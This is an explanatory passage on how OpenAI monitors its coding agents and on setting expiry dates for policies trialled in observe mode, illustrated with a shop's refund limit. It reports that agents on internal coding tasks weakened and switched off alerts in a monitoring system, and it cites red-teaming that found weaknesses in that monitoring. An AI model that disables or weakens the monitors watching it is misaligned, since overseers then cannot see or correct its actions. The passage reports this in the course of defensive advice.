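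For advanced training runs and the coding agents, all activity goes directly to the second check. This check runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards running it at intervals of at most 30 minutes, which would be a large improvement over March, when the review of a three-day session began only after the session ended.

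There is less evidence about how well the system resists the agents it monitors. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found several new vulnerabilities in the monitoring as it stood up to 21 July, before these changes. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened and switched off alerts in a monitoring system (Ghaffary, 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). A team should keep the settings for alerts and pauses where its agents can't change them.

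### An expiry date for observe mode

Response deadlines cover single alerts, but a policy's trial also needs an end date. When the team switches on observe mode, it can record that date, the owner and what will happen if nobody decides by then.

The hard part is choosing what the policy does by default when its monitoring period ends. If it starts enforcing automatically, it may block thousands of customers while its owner is on holiday. If it switches off automatically, the team loses its log and any chance of noticing an attack. If it keeps logging without blocking, the expiry date has no effect.

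The shop could choose the default based on the harm, much as it did for the starting modes. It could start enforcing a rule against sending customer records to unknown addresses on the rule's expiry date, since a wrongful block does little damage. It could keep the $500 refund limit in observe mode for another two weeks while the decision passes to the owner's manager, who has to enforce the limit, withdraw it or sign an extension.

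An extension should require some effort from the person who signs it. The shop's form could include fields for the number of would-be blocks nobody has read, the money lost to improper refunds since the last decision, and the specific evidence needed to make a final decision. If the 24 improper refunds in the first six weeks averaged $620, the manager would be acknowledging losses of about $15,000 and expecting a similar amount in the next six weeks. She may still decide to wait, for instance until the exemption for manager-approved refunds has had its own trial, but the form will record her name and the new date.
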